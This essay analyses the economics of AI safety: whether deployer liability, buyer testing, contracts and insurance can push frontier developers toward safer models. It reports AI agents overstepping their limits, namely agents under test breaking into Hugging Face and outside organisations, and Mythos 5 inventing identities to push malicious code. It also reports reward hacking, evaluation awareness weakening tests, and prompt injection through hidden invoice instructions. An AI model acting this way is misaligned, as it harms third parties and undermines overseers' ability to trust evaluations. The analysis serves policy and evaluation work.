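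Gertz and Kilcrease are fairly optimistic about companies as AI customers. Established businesses tend to be cautious, their cybersecurity staff monitor the software they use, and industry insiders expect these businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue. Developers might then compete to show that their models are reliable, which would have some benefit for everyone else.

That benefit would be incidental. The insurer wants to know whether the claims agent will break insurance law or pay fraudulent claims. It has little commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station, and a developer could satisfy the insurer completely without reducing that risk.

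Governments come closest to bearing all the losses from a catastrophe, and they can write safety requirements into their contracts. But they are also customers with their own aims. Gertz and Kilcrease cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a case of a government buyer pressing a developer to relax its safeguards.

### Harm without a buyer

Some of the most capable models do much of their work before anyone outside the company can buy them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Developers use such systems to write code and speed up research on the next model. They often remove safeguards that customers would encounter, and may let the systems read confidential code, change experimental software or start training runs.

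When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers examine it and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal use produces none of these signals. Customers cannot reward careful internal use or punish carelessness if they do not know that the system exists.

When a developer deploys a model internally, it is its own customer, and no outside buyer could be better informed. It may still be unaware of some risks, as the previous section explained, but it has access to the model, the training records and the staff who built it. However, the developer has no more reason than the insurer to consider harm to outsiders, so internal use may not be as safe as it would be if missing information were the main problem.

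Kwon and Casper give the example of security. Protecting a valuable internal model may require computers with no internet connection, employee monitoring and tight limits on access. These measures cost money and slow the work, while a company that moves faster can use its model to extend its lead. If the model were stolen, part of the harm would fall on whoever the thief used it to attack. Kwon and Casper reason from incentives and do not estimate how much developers underspend. Gertz and Kilcrease note in favour of internal use that fewer people have access to the model and can misuse it.

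Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although their test environment should have isolated them. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. According to its incident report, OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, that its agents were the likely attackers. Anthropic also disclosed in July, Anadolu Agency reported, that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

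Trout had used a similar scenario in 2025 as a hypothetical example of a large accident that harms third parties. In it, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The real incidents differed in scale and detail, but they also happened without a sale. The insurer loses almost nothing when a developer's test damages another company, even if it knows every fact about the incident. At most, it might take the incident as a sign that the developer is generally careless and buy elsewhere.

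The developer's own lack of information contributed to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own agents. Giving customers that information would not have stopped the attack, and a duty on deployers would not have applied, because the test involved no deployer. Cases like this are the clearest exception to the claim that the market failure is on the demand side.

### Where better-informed buyers would help

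The demand-side thesis works best for unreliable output that costs the buyer money. If a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy and the company has to honour it, the company has a strong reason to prefer a more accurate model next time, so better information for buyers could change what developers build. Trout finds much less evidence of serious distortions for such frequent, small accidents than for catastrophes. He notes that users can consult published comparisons of how often models hallucinate, although business customers still struggle to foresee the effects of using a model throughout their operations.

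However, even ordinary errors can cost both the insurer and claimants money. Suppose the claims agent misjudges 400 of the insurer's 20,000 claims each year, paying $1,000 too much on half of them and $1,000 too little on the other half. The overpayments cost the insurer $200,000, and it would pay up to that amount to prevent them. The underpayments cost claimants $200,000 and save the insurer the same sum, so the errors cancel out in its accounts. An insurer that examined individual files would discover both kinds of error, but it would have a financial reason to correct only the overpayments unless claimants complained, sued or left for another insurer.

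## How far enterprise buyers can assess the risks of a frontier model

Version A of the economic argument starts from the premise that buyers cannot judge how risky a frontier model is (A1). A large insurer is a fair test of this premise because it employs actuaries, security staff and claims handlers. Before connecting a model to its claims system, the insurer can read what others have published about the model and try it on years of its own settled claims, but it cannot learn some facts about the model however much it spends.

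### What the insurer can read

The insurer would probably start with the system card, a document in which the developer describes a model's tests, results and safeguards. Developers differ greatly in how much they disclose, there and elsewhere. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked whether 13 developers of general-purpose models had made 100 items of information public. Two researchers scored each item independently, and the developers could then contest the scores. The index covers the developers' flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. These results matter most to an insurer:

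| Information | Developers that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Which risks the developer considered | 9 |
| What level of risk it would find unacceptable | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts with which others could repeat the risk tests | 1 |
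| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

Nearly all the developers reported what their models could do, but fewer than a third reported the results of risk tests. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue the developer.

Even the capability scores are hard to interpret. They usually come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A model may score well from memorization if its training data included the same tasks, and no developer disclosed enough for the insurer to work out how far to discount the scores.

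The average total fell from 58 points in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, tightened others and kept only nine unchanged. The number of developers that prepared their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and developers that do so tend to score higher. A few developers did withdraw information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

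The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. It is more useful for deciding what to ask suppliers. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) suggests that companies use it to draw up questions, such as how a supplier monitors a model after release.

Buyers can use outside evaluations to answer some questions that system cards leave open, such as how vulnerable a model is to indirect prompt injection, the attack used in the repair invoice with hidden text. The start-up Gray Swan tests models for this and 16 other hazards. According to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the chance of compromise across 15 different attacks was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in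 which a model exploits gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. The rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences this large between models can help a buyer choose one. An insurer that judges its claims agent by how fast it closes files might well encounter reward hacking. But the insurer has to check the results for the specific hazard and model, since Google supplied both the best performer on one measure and the worst on the other. A low success rate for attacks also gives limited assurance if an attacker can try again. If a hidden instruction worked 2.3% of the time, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls their conclusions, although it has also developed safety tests with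 Nvidia, whose model it ranked as the most vulnerable to injection.

The developer may also show the insurer certificates. A security certificate covers how a company protects its computers and data, which has little bearing on how often a model misreads an insurance policy. There are also standards for managing AI risks, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the main ones, including ISO/IEC 42001, primarily address narrow AI systems. Standards bodies largely developed them before general-purpose models appeared. A certificate under such a standard may show that the developer has orderly procedures but reveal little about the model.

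### Whether a government has tested the model

Developers voluntarily let the UK's AI Security Institute test many frontier models before release, and a buyer might take the institute's involvement as a good sign. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

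Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported that it had declined to submit the model to the institute beforehand, although it had given similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model the institute had missed. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons. At about the same time, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A legal commentary published by Mondaq presents the Mythos case as showing the limits of voluntary testing. The missed evaluation had little practical effect on an ordinary insurer, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners.

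Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The administration reversed that request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Britain has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could pay for more tests but would not require any developer to provide a model.

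An insurer comparing models that September could infer little from a missing test, because the developer might have had something to hide or might have been complying with a request from its own government. A completed test is only slightly easier to interpret. The institute used to be called the AI Safety Institute, and Raconteur takes the new name as a sign that it now concentrates on security and gives less attention to matters such as algorithmic bias. It is therefore unlikely to test for wrongful refusals of claims. Raconteur advises buyers to develop their own procurement standards and to treat a frontier model like any other security-critical software.

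### Running the model on the insurer's own claims

The insurer can learn much more about its own risks by testing the agent itself. It might proceed in six steps:

1. It defines the failures that matter, such as a wrong payment, a wrongful refusal or the disclosure of another customer's data, and decides how often it could tolerate each.
2. It draws a random sample of settled claims. Experienced handlers agree on the right answer for each one, because some of the original decisions were mistaken.
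3. It runs the sample through the complete agent, with the same instructions, files and permissions as in real use, but connects it to a copy of the payment system.
4. It adds difficult cases, including rare policies, poor photographs and invoices with planted instructions, and counts the results separately from those of the random sample.
5. It lets the agent process new claims alongside the staff, without acting on its conclusions.
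6. It allows the agent to make small payments, and staff recheck a random share of its decisions, including refusals.

The first step in evaluating a model is to define what a good result would be in the setting where people will use it, and this step is easy to skip. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, argues in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that much of what the AI industry calls evaluation is really benchmarking, which yields a score without that step.

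Such a test reveals frequent errors quickly. Suppose the agent misjudges 2% of claims. In a random sample of 3,000, the insurer should find about 60 mistakes and can conclude that the true rate probably lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. If it tries a second model that misjudges 3%, it should find about 90 mistakes, usually enough to show which model is better. At 20,000 claims a year, the insurer receives 3,000 new ones in about eight weeks.

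### What a test without failures proves

Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Suppose the agent handles n representative claims without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the insurer can rule out any failure rate at which it would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The limit is the value of p at which

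(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a year among the insurer's 20,000 claims, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02, or one every 50 years |

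The true failure rate may be far lower than the limit, or even zero. The test can't distinguish a very good agent from one that would fail a thousand times in a million claims.

Whether a limit of one failure in a thousand claims is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Twenty overpayments of $1,000 a year would cost the insurer $20,000, which it may accept in exchange for faster claims handling. If a failure would release every customer's medical file, that limit is useless. To bring it down to one in a million, the insurer would need to test as many claims as it receives in 150 years. If a handler took ten minutes to check each result, the checking would take half a million hours.

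A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit from about 1,000 to about 1,600 failures in a million. If the insurer then rewrote the agent's instructions until the agent handled that claim correctly, it would need new claims for the next test, because it would have fitted the agent to the old ones. Running the same 300 claims ten times each couldn't replace the 3,000 trials. The repetitions would show how much the model's answers to the same claim vary, but not how it handles claims outside the 300.

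### Why the real limit is usually weaker

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the claims the agent will handle. Suppose storm claims make up 1% of the insurer's past files. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them, and even if the agent handled all 30 correctly, its failure rate on storm claims could plausibly be as high as 10%. That would mean up to about 20 failures in a normal year with 200 storm claims, and up to about 200 in a year when a severe storm raises the number to 2,000.

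Fraud is harder to assess because fraudsters choose what they submit. Invoices from before the insurer used an AI agent contain few hidden instructions to AI agents, and the insurer can only test for attacks it already knows. A random sample of past files therefore cannot predict what happens once a hidden instruction that works spreads among fraudsters.

Updates shorten the useful life of any test. If the developer replaces the model every three months, each version handles about 5,000 of the insurer's claims. Even if staff checked every claim and found no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above six in 10,000 before the next update. Good results with the old version still justify some confidence in the new one, but the rule of three doesn't apply across versions. All 13 developers in the transparency index published change logs, so an attentive customer would at least learn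 of major changes. But six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose a protocol for introducing and retiring versions, which makes it harder for the insurer to know whether it is still using the version it tested.

The test may also fail to reveal a failure that occurs. If it reveals a share s of failures, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If the people checking the results notice only half of the wrongful refusals, because the agent gives plausible reasons for them, the failure rate could still be as high as 2,000 in a million after 3,000 trials with no detected failures.

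A model that recognises when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, has the same effect. If the model detected 90% of the insurer's test cases and behaved well in those because it had detected them, only 300 of the 3,000 trials would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to one in a hundred. If it detected every test case, the results would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

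A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard this effect is to estimate. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute noticed data leaving one of its test systems. It reviewed 122 runs of a hacking challenge by several models and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In one run, it invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, which the project did not accept. The institute said that its investigations had found no evidence of resulting harm, and that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

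Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If the developer and a government laboratory cannot agree on this, the insurer has little hope of estimating s by itself.

An insurer has one advantage over a laboratory, which is that it can test the agent on new claims alongside its staff. The files are real and need not differ from ordinary work. A model would have fewer clues that its conclusions will have no effect, though it might still detect that the payment system never responds as usual.

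### What stays closed

A customer that uses a model by API cannot inspect its training data. In the transparency index, the average developer disclosed only 15% of the items about the properties of those data, and eight of the 13 disclosed none. The insurer might want to know, for instance, whether the model learned about property claims mainly from a country with different building standards. It can look for the resulting mistakes in its own files, but only for the kinds of mistakes it thinks to check.

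The insurer could choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It could run the model on its own computers, keep one version indefinitely and test it with the safeguards removed. It still would not learn how the developer had assembled the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Open models also did worse overall than closed ones in Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, so the insurer might gain control over its model but get an agent that is more likely to follow such instructions.

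With a closed model, ordinary customers also cannot see how it behaves without the developer's safeguards. This hardly matters for ordinary claims work, since the insurer will use the model with its safeguards in place. It would matter if an intruder got into the insurer's account and bypassed the safeguards, because the insurer would not know what the model could then do. A few organisations can see more. The AI Security Institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking in the tests that led to the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 to its approved partners with relaxed safeguards.

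Customers often learn of incidents late, if at all. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government health statistics website, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An insurer that chose its supplier in July or August could not have considered the incident. Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Customers could not tell from that total which incidents involved models like theirs. In October, the Trump administration's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Reports to a government would help the insurer only if officials published them or passed on warnings.

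### How organisations go about it

Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the American hospital group Mount Sinai, told Fathom that the group uses language models to grade the output of its AI-assisted clinical tools, requires people to sign off on results and calculates error rates. But he does not think anyone has a complete method for assuring such systems, and he points out that a hospital cannot know when its first or only serious error will come.

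Fathom warns that reviewers may trust the system too readily or tire of its alerts. Suppose the insurer's agent makes 400 errors a year and a person reviews every decision. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the first month, errors get through at a rate of 40 a year. If they later grow bored and catch only 50%, the rate rises to 200 a year, even though the model has not changed.

Gusto sells payroll and personnel software to more than 500,000 small businesses. It uses policy experts, lawyers and AI tools to track changes in state and federal rules, and human experts check the guidance that its customer-facing tools rely on. This check on the information that reaches customers works even if Gusto knows little about the model's inner workings.

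The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, reached a similar view when it reviewed how firms use and prepare for frontier models with hacking capabilities. According to the law firm TLT (2026), it found that the benefit a firm gets from these models depends on its governance, controls and human oversight, not on which model it uses. It also warned that the technology is uncovering software weaknesses faster than many firms can respond. The review concerned cybersecurity, and the finding about model choice may not carry over to claims decisions, where two models could treat the same ambiguous policy very differently.

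The British government has published a new toolkit for organisations that design, buy or deploy AI systems. According to TLT, it sorts the risks into nine categories, including fairness, security and legal compliance. A town council without AI specialists could use it to decide what to ask a supplier. But the toolkit does not require the supplier to answer, and the council would still need someone able to judge the answers.

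A buyer that lacks the skills to assess a model could hire an outside evaluator, but it would also struggle to judge the evaluator. Chowdhury told Fathom that companies have no standard way to vet evaluators and no shared definition of independence. Nadkarni considers external audits of every use unworkable, but says they are almost standard for high-risk decisions. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, complained about vendors that buy badges from compliance firms after a constrained demonstration. He also said that software companies routinely present the underlying model's reputation as proof that their own product is safe. An insurer that bought a claims agent instead of building one would therefore need to test the whole product.

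These interviews show what well-equipped organisations do, but not how many others do the same. Fathom advocates shared standards and independent verification, and some of the people it quotes work in evaluation or invest in companies that need evaluation done.

### What buyers know better than developers

The insurer has an advantage in testing because it knows its own work, while frontier developers, as Fathom notes, largely cannot see how customers use their models. The insurer's 3,000 files are better evidence of whether a particular agent handles household claims well than any benchmark the developer could run.

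Large customers can also ask for evidence that developers do not publish, and may receive it under a confidentiality agreement. The transparency index covers only public information, so it may understate what these customers know. The three highest-scoring developers, IBM (95 points), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses and averaged 78 points. The five big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored in the middle. The high scores may reflect demand for openness from business customers, although the three firms may also have chosen openness to compete with larger rivals. One company that declined to take part told the researchers that this type of transparency was not appropriate for developers that focus on business customers.

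The insurer can limit some losses without estimating the model's failure rate. If the payment system allows the agent to pay no more than $500 per claim and $20,000 per day, fraud cannot cost the insurer more than $20,000 a day, whatever the model does. This is the strongest reply to A1, because it means a buyer may not need to judge the model to use it safely. But it works only for harms the insurer can cap. A payment limit does not protect a claimant from a wrongful refusal, or prevent an agent that needs to read medical reports from leaking them.

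### Differences by type of risk and size of buyer

A smaller insurer with 500 claims a year would need six years to collect the 3,000 cases that its larger competitor receives in eight weeks, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

| Risk | Insurer with 20,000 claims a year | Insurer with 500 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | Can measure them within weeks and compare suppliers | Can detect bad faults, but not small differences between models |
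| Attacks on the agent | Can test known attacks on its own system and cap some losses, but cannot predict new attacks | Depends on published tests and on its software supplier |
| Misuse of the model through its account | Can restrict and monitor access, but cannot test the model without safeguards | Depends on the access controls its supplier offers |
| Catastrophe outside the company | Can read what developers and public institutes report | Can read the same reports, but probably has nobody to interpret them |

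For routine errors, A1 is largely false of big companies that test properly. They can find out within two months whether one model makes noticeably more mistakes than another, and can reward the better developer by buying from it. A1 is closer to the truth for small companies. Many will buy a finished product from a software company like Gusto, which could test it once for all its customers. Small buyers then have to judge the software company, which may be easier than judging a frontier model but leaves them exposed to the borrowed reputations that Garland describes.

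For attacks and misuse, A1 is partly true of every buyer. A large insurer can test how its agent responds to the attacks it knows about, and it can use published tests to avoid the most vulnerable models. But a year without incidents does not show that the agent is secure, because perhaps nobody tried to fool it.

For catastrophic risks, A1 is true of nearly all buyers, and being larger helps very little. A bank with 100 million transactions a year would pass the three million mark in 11 days, but it would learn from them how well the model processes payments, not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid or what it might do in the developer's own laboratory. If a law required the insurer to assess such risks, its staff could do little more than collect the developer's system card and any reports by public institutes.

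## Whether duties on deployers reach developers through prices, contracts and insurance

Suppose a law makes the insurer compensate everyone its claims agent harms. The insurer then has a reason to avoid models that are likely to harm claimants, which gives developers a reason to build safer ones, even though the law does not apply to them. This is pass-back, the process by which a duty on deployers changes developers' conduct through prices, contracts and choice of supplier. Version A of the economic argument depends on it, because premise A4 is that developers would respond to a duty on their customers.

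The same claim came up while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) describes and rejects the claim that the law needed to bind only the companies at the end of the supply chain. On this view, a small business that had to meet safety standards would buy only from developers that gave it enough information and guarantees to trust the final product.

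### Why it might not matter which firm is liable

The economic case for pass-back goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which argued that two parties who can bargain freely and at no expense will agree on the cheapest way to deal with a harm, whichever of them is legally liable. Koichi Hamada applied this reasoning to products in *Liability Rules and Income Distribution in Product Liability* (1976). Manufacturers charge more when they are liable, and customers will pay less when they must bear the loss themselves, so the difference in price cancels out the difference in liability.

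Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987) explains why a manufacturer's incentive to make a product safer depends on what its customers know. Customers who know how risky a product is consider its full price, which is the purchase price plus the losses they expect from using it. The manufacturer then gains by making the product safer, even if it has no liability. This incentive is missing when customers misjudge the risk or when the product harms strangers, who never buy it.

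The flaw in the earlier example causes $10 million of expected harm and costs $3 million to repair. Suppose that supplying the model costs the developer $20 million, and that competition keeps the price equal to the developer's costs, including any damages it expects to pay. Suppose also that the law requires the developer and deployer together to pay compensation for all the harm.

| Who pays for the harm | Price of the flawed model | Insurer's own expected damages | Insurer's total cost, flawed model | Insurer's total cost, repaired model |
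|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $20m | $10m | $30m | $23m |
| Developer | $30m | $0 | $30m | $23m |
| Half each | $25m | $5m | $30m | $23m |

If the insurer is liable, it pays for the repair, as before. If the developer is liable, it makes the repair to avoid $10 million in damages and raises its price from $20 million to $23 million. In both cases the flaw is fixed and the insurer pays $23 million in total.

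The numbers are not a coincidence. Let k be the cost of supplying the model, H the expected harm, c the cost of the repair and a the share of the harm for which the insurer is liable. The flawed model costs the insurer

k + (1 − a)H + aH = k + H

while the repaired model costs it k + c. The share a cancels out, so the insurer buys the repaired model whenever c < H.

This result requires someone in the chain to pay for all the harm. In the original example, third parties bore $8 million of it and the flaw remained. A deployer-only rule therefore has this effect only if it makes deployers pay for the harm. If the law only required the insurer to file a risk assessment, the insurer would look for a developer whose documents made the assessment easy to write, and that developer might not have the safest model.

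### Three conditions that can fail

The result also depends on full information, free bargaining and solvent parties.

Suppose the insurer cannot check whether the developer has made the repair. As in a market for lemons, the insurer will then refuse to pay extra, and a developer that does make the repair cannot recover its cost. If the law made the developer liable instead, the insurer would not need to check, because a developer that skipped the repair would save $3 million but expect to pay $10 million in damages.

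The two firms could achieve the same effect by contract. The developer could give a warranty, a promise about the model's quality, and agree to cover the damages if the flaw harmed claimants. The insurer would still be liable to claimants, but the developer would end up paying. Warranties are therefore a good test of whether pass-back works for faults that buyers cannot see. If it does, we should find developers offering warranties.

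Now suppose the buyer is a small insurer that, like the start-ups discussed earlier, is partly judgment-proof. It would go bankrupt long before it had compensated every victim, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and it will pay no more than that for a repair that costs $3 million. Four such insurers could cover the cost by paying $750,000 each. But if the developer serves everyone the same model, each insurer benefits from the repair even if it doesn't pay, so each may wait for the others to pay.

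Bargaining can also cost too much. Suppose the $10 million of liability is spread over 500 small insurers, so that each expects to pay $20,000. If negotiating special terms would cost each one $25,000 in legal fees, none will do it. A developer competing for their business could avoid this problem by repairing the model and adding $6,000 to each insurer's price, which would raise the necessary $3 million. But the insurers would accept the higher price only if they could tell that the model was safer, or trusted the developer's word.

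### What developers promise their customers

In 2023, developers' standard terms promised customers very little. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, read the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", meaning that the customer accepts them with any faults, disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most types of damage. The institute wrote that all five capped their remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid, although its table shows such a cap for only four.

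Some terms shifted more risk to customers by requiring an indemnity, a promise to cover the developer's losses from certain legal claims. Anthropic's was the broadest, requiring businesses that used its models by API to cover it against essentially any claim related to that access, even if they had followed its terms. The institute concluded that developers did not voluntarily give customers the assurance that the pass-back argument requires.

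This evidence is weaker than it looks because the AI Act was not yet law, and European deployers did not have the duties that were supposed to make them demand better terms. Pass-back might still happen, with developers offering warranties once their customers need them.

Three years later, the standard terms are more generous about intellectual property but still contain few promises about safety. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

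| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What does it promise about quality? | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Nothing; "as is" |
| How much will it pay a customer for ordinary breaches? | At most what the customer paid in the past 12 months | At most the customer's fees for the past 12 months |
| Who judges whether an output is suitable? | The customer | The customer, including where a person should review it |
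| Does it cover intellectual property claims against the customer? | Yes, with no cap | Yes, with no cap |
| When must the customer cover claims against the developer? | When they relate to the customer's own application or content, or to a breach of the agreement | When they relate to data the customer submits, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules |

Google's terms are similar. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that limits Google's liability for its Gemini API to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the breach. Google Cloud covers customers who follow responsible practices against intellectual property claims over its training data and its models' output.

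Suppose the insurer pays a developer $500,000 a year and has to pay $10 million in compensation because of the claims agent's faults. Even if the insurer proved that the developer had broken the contract, it would recover at most 5% of its loss. It might recover nothing, because both companies' terms generally exclude indirect losses and neither company promises that its model will judge claims correctly.

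OpenAI's agreement can also require the deployer to pay OpenAI. The claims agent is the insurer's own application, so if a claimant sued OpenAI over a wrongful refusal, the insurer would apparently have to cover OpenAI's costs, and the 12-month cap does not apply to that payment. This also matters for Version B, because a law that made developers liable might still leave deployers paying unless it prevented developers from shifting the cost by contract.

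OpenAI's *Service terms*, which the company updated in November 2026, treat its own agent features in much the same way. Users decide what access and authority to give these agents, must supervise them, and are responsible for what they do.

### Why copyright risk passes back

The best evidence that liability passes back from deployers to developers is the protection that developers now offer against copyright claims. Microsoft promised in late 2023 to cover customers of its Copilot tools against such claims. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) reports that companies including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months, and that the protection became a competitive requirement. Anthropic's protection took effect for API customers on 1 January 2024 (Durner, *Anthropic Indemnification*). Anthropic has also narrowed the indemnity it demands from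 customers since the Future of Life Institute read its terms.

This is roughly what the theory predicts. Customers worried that rights holders might sue them, they could not inspect the training data, and developers competed by taking on the risk. The protection became part of the standard terms, so customers did not have to negotiate for it individually.

Copyright also suits this kind of promise unusually well. Developers choose the training data and have to defend their use of it in court anyway. They can exclude from coverage the main ways customers might increase the risk. OpenAI withdraws its protection if a customer knew an output probably infringed someone's rights, or switched off a relevant filter. Anthropic does not cover claims to the extent they arise from combining its model with other companies' technology.

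Wrongful refusals are harder for a developer to cover by warranty because they depend on the insurer's instructions, its data and the quality of its human review. A developer that promised to pay for them would be taking on the risk of work it cannot see, and the insurer could then save money by reviewing fewer files. Some of the missing warranties would therefore be absent even if customers had plenty of bargaining power.

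But customers often lack that power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from any other kind of supplier, because only a handful of developers offer frontier models. It partly defends the developers on the grounds that they lack the data to price their own risks, so they can hardly be expected to take on their customers' risks as well.

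According to CSIS, the intellectual property indemnities do not cover claims over deaths and injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud, cyberattacks or regulatory fines. The general liability cap applies to those claims. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately, so the published terms probably understate the protection some of them receive.

Developers can respond to deployers' liability even if they give no warranty, because they lose business when a customer switches to a safer model. The insurer can measure routine errors within weeks, so a law that made it pay for wrongful refusals could well influence which model it buys, and so what developers build. The law would be much less effective against rare failures, because the insurer cannot measure them before it buys and the developer will not promise to pay for them.

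### Insurance against harm from AI

The insurer also buys insurance for its own liability, from a company known in the trade as a carrier. A carrier has many clients and could in principle check models that each of them would struggle to assess alone.

Suppose the insurer is liable for all $10 million of the expected harm and buys full cover. Leaving aside the carrier's own costs, a carrier that could recognise the flaw would charge $10 million more to cover the flawed model than the repaired one. The insurer would pay $3 million for the repair to get the lower premium, without having to understand the model itself, and the developer would make the sale.

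A carrier that could not recognise the flaw might assume that half its clients used repaired models and charge everyone $5 million. The insurer would then gain nothing from the repair and would not pay for it, although it would have done so without insurance. The carrier could restore some incentive by leaving the insurer to pay 20% of any loss, but the insurer's expected loss would then be $2 million, still less than the cost of the repair. A 40% share would raise the expected loss to $4 million, enough to justify the repair, but would remove much of the protection the insurer wanted.

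Insurers are currently much closer to the second case. According to CSIS, they cannot see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the controls the clients describe exist. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers collected little data on clients' use of AI and didn't always know whether a client used it.

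In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including the one on information asymmetry, and raised serious concerns on five more. Losses are also hard to predict. An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

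Insurers also fear that one fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of clients at once. Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. If 1,000 clients each have an independent 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer should expect about ten losses a year and will rarely face more than 20. If the losses all happen together because the clients use the same model, the insurer will usually face none, but in about one year out of a hundred it will face 1,000.

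Many carriers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which publishes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025, and the one for general liability took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 carriers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. But carriers that have permission to exclude AI may not do so. AIG obtained permission and said it had no current plans to use it. Most existing policies did not mention AI and presumably still covered it.

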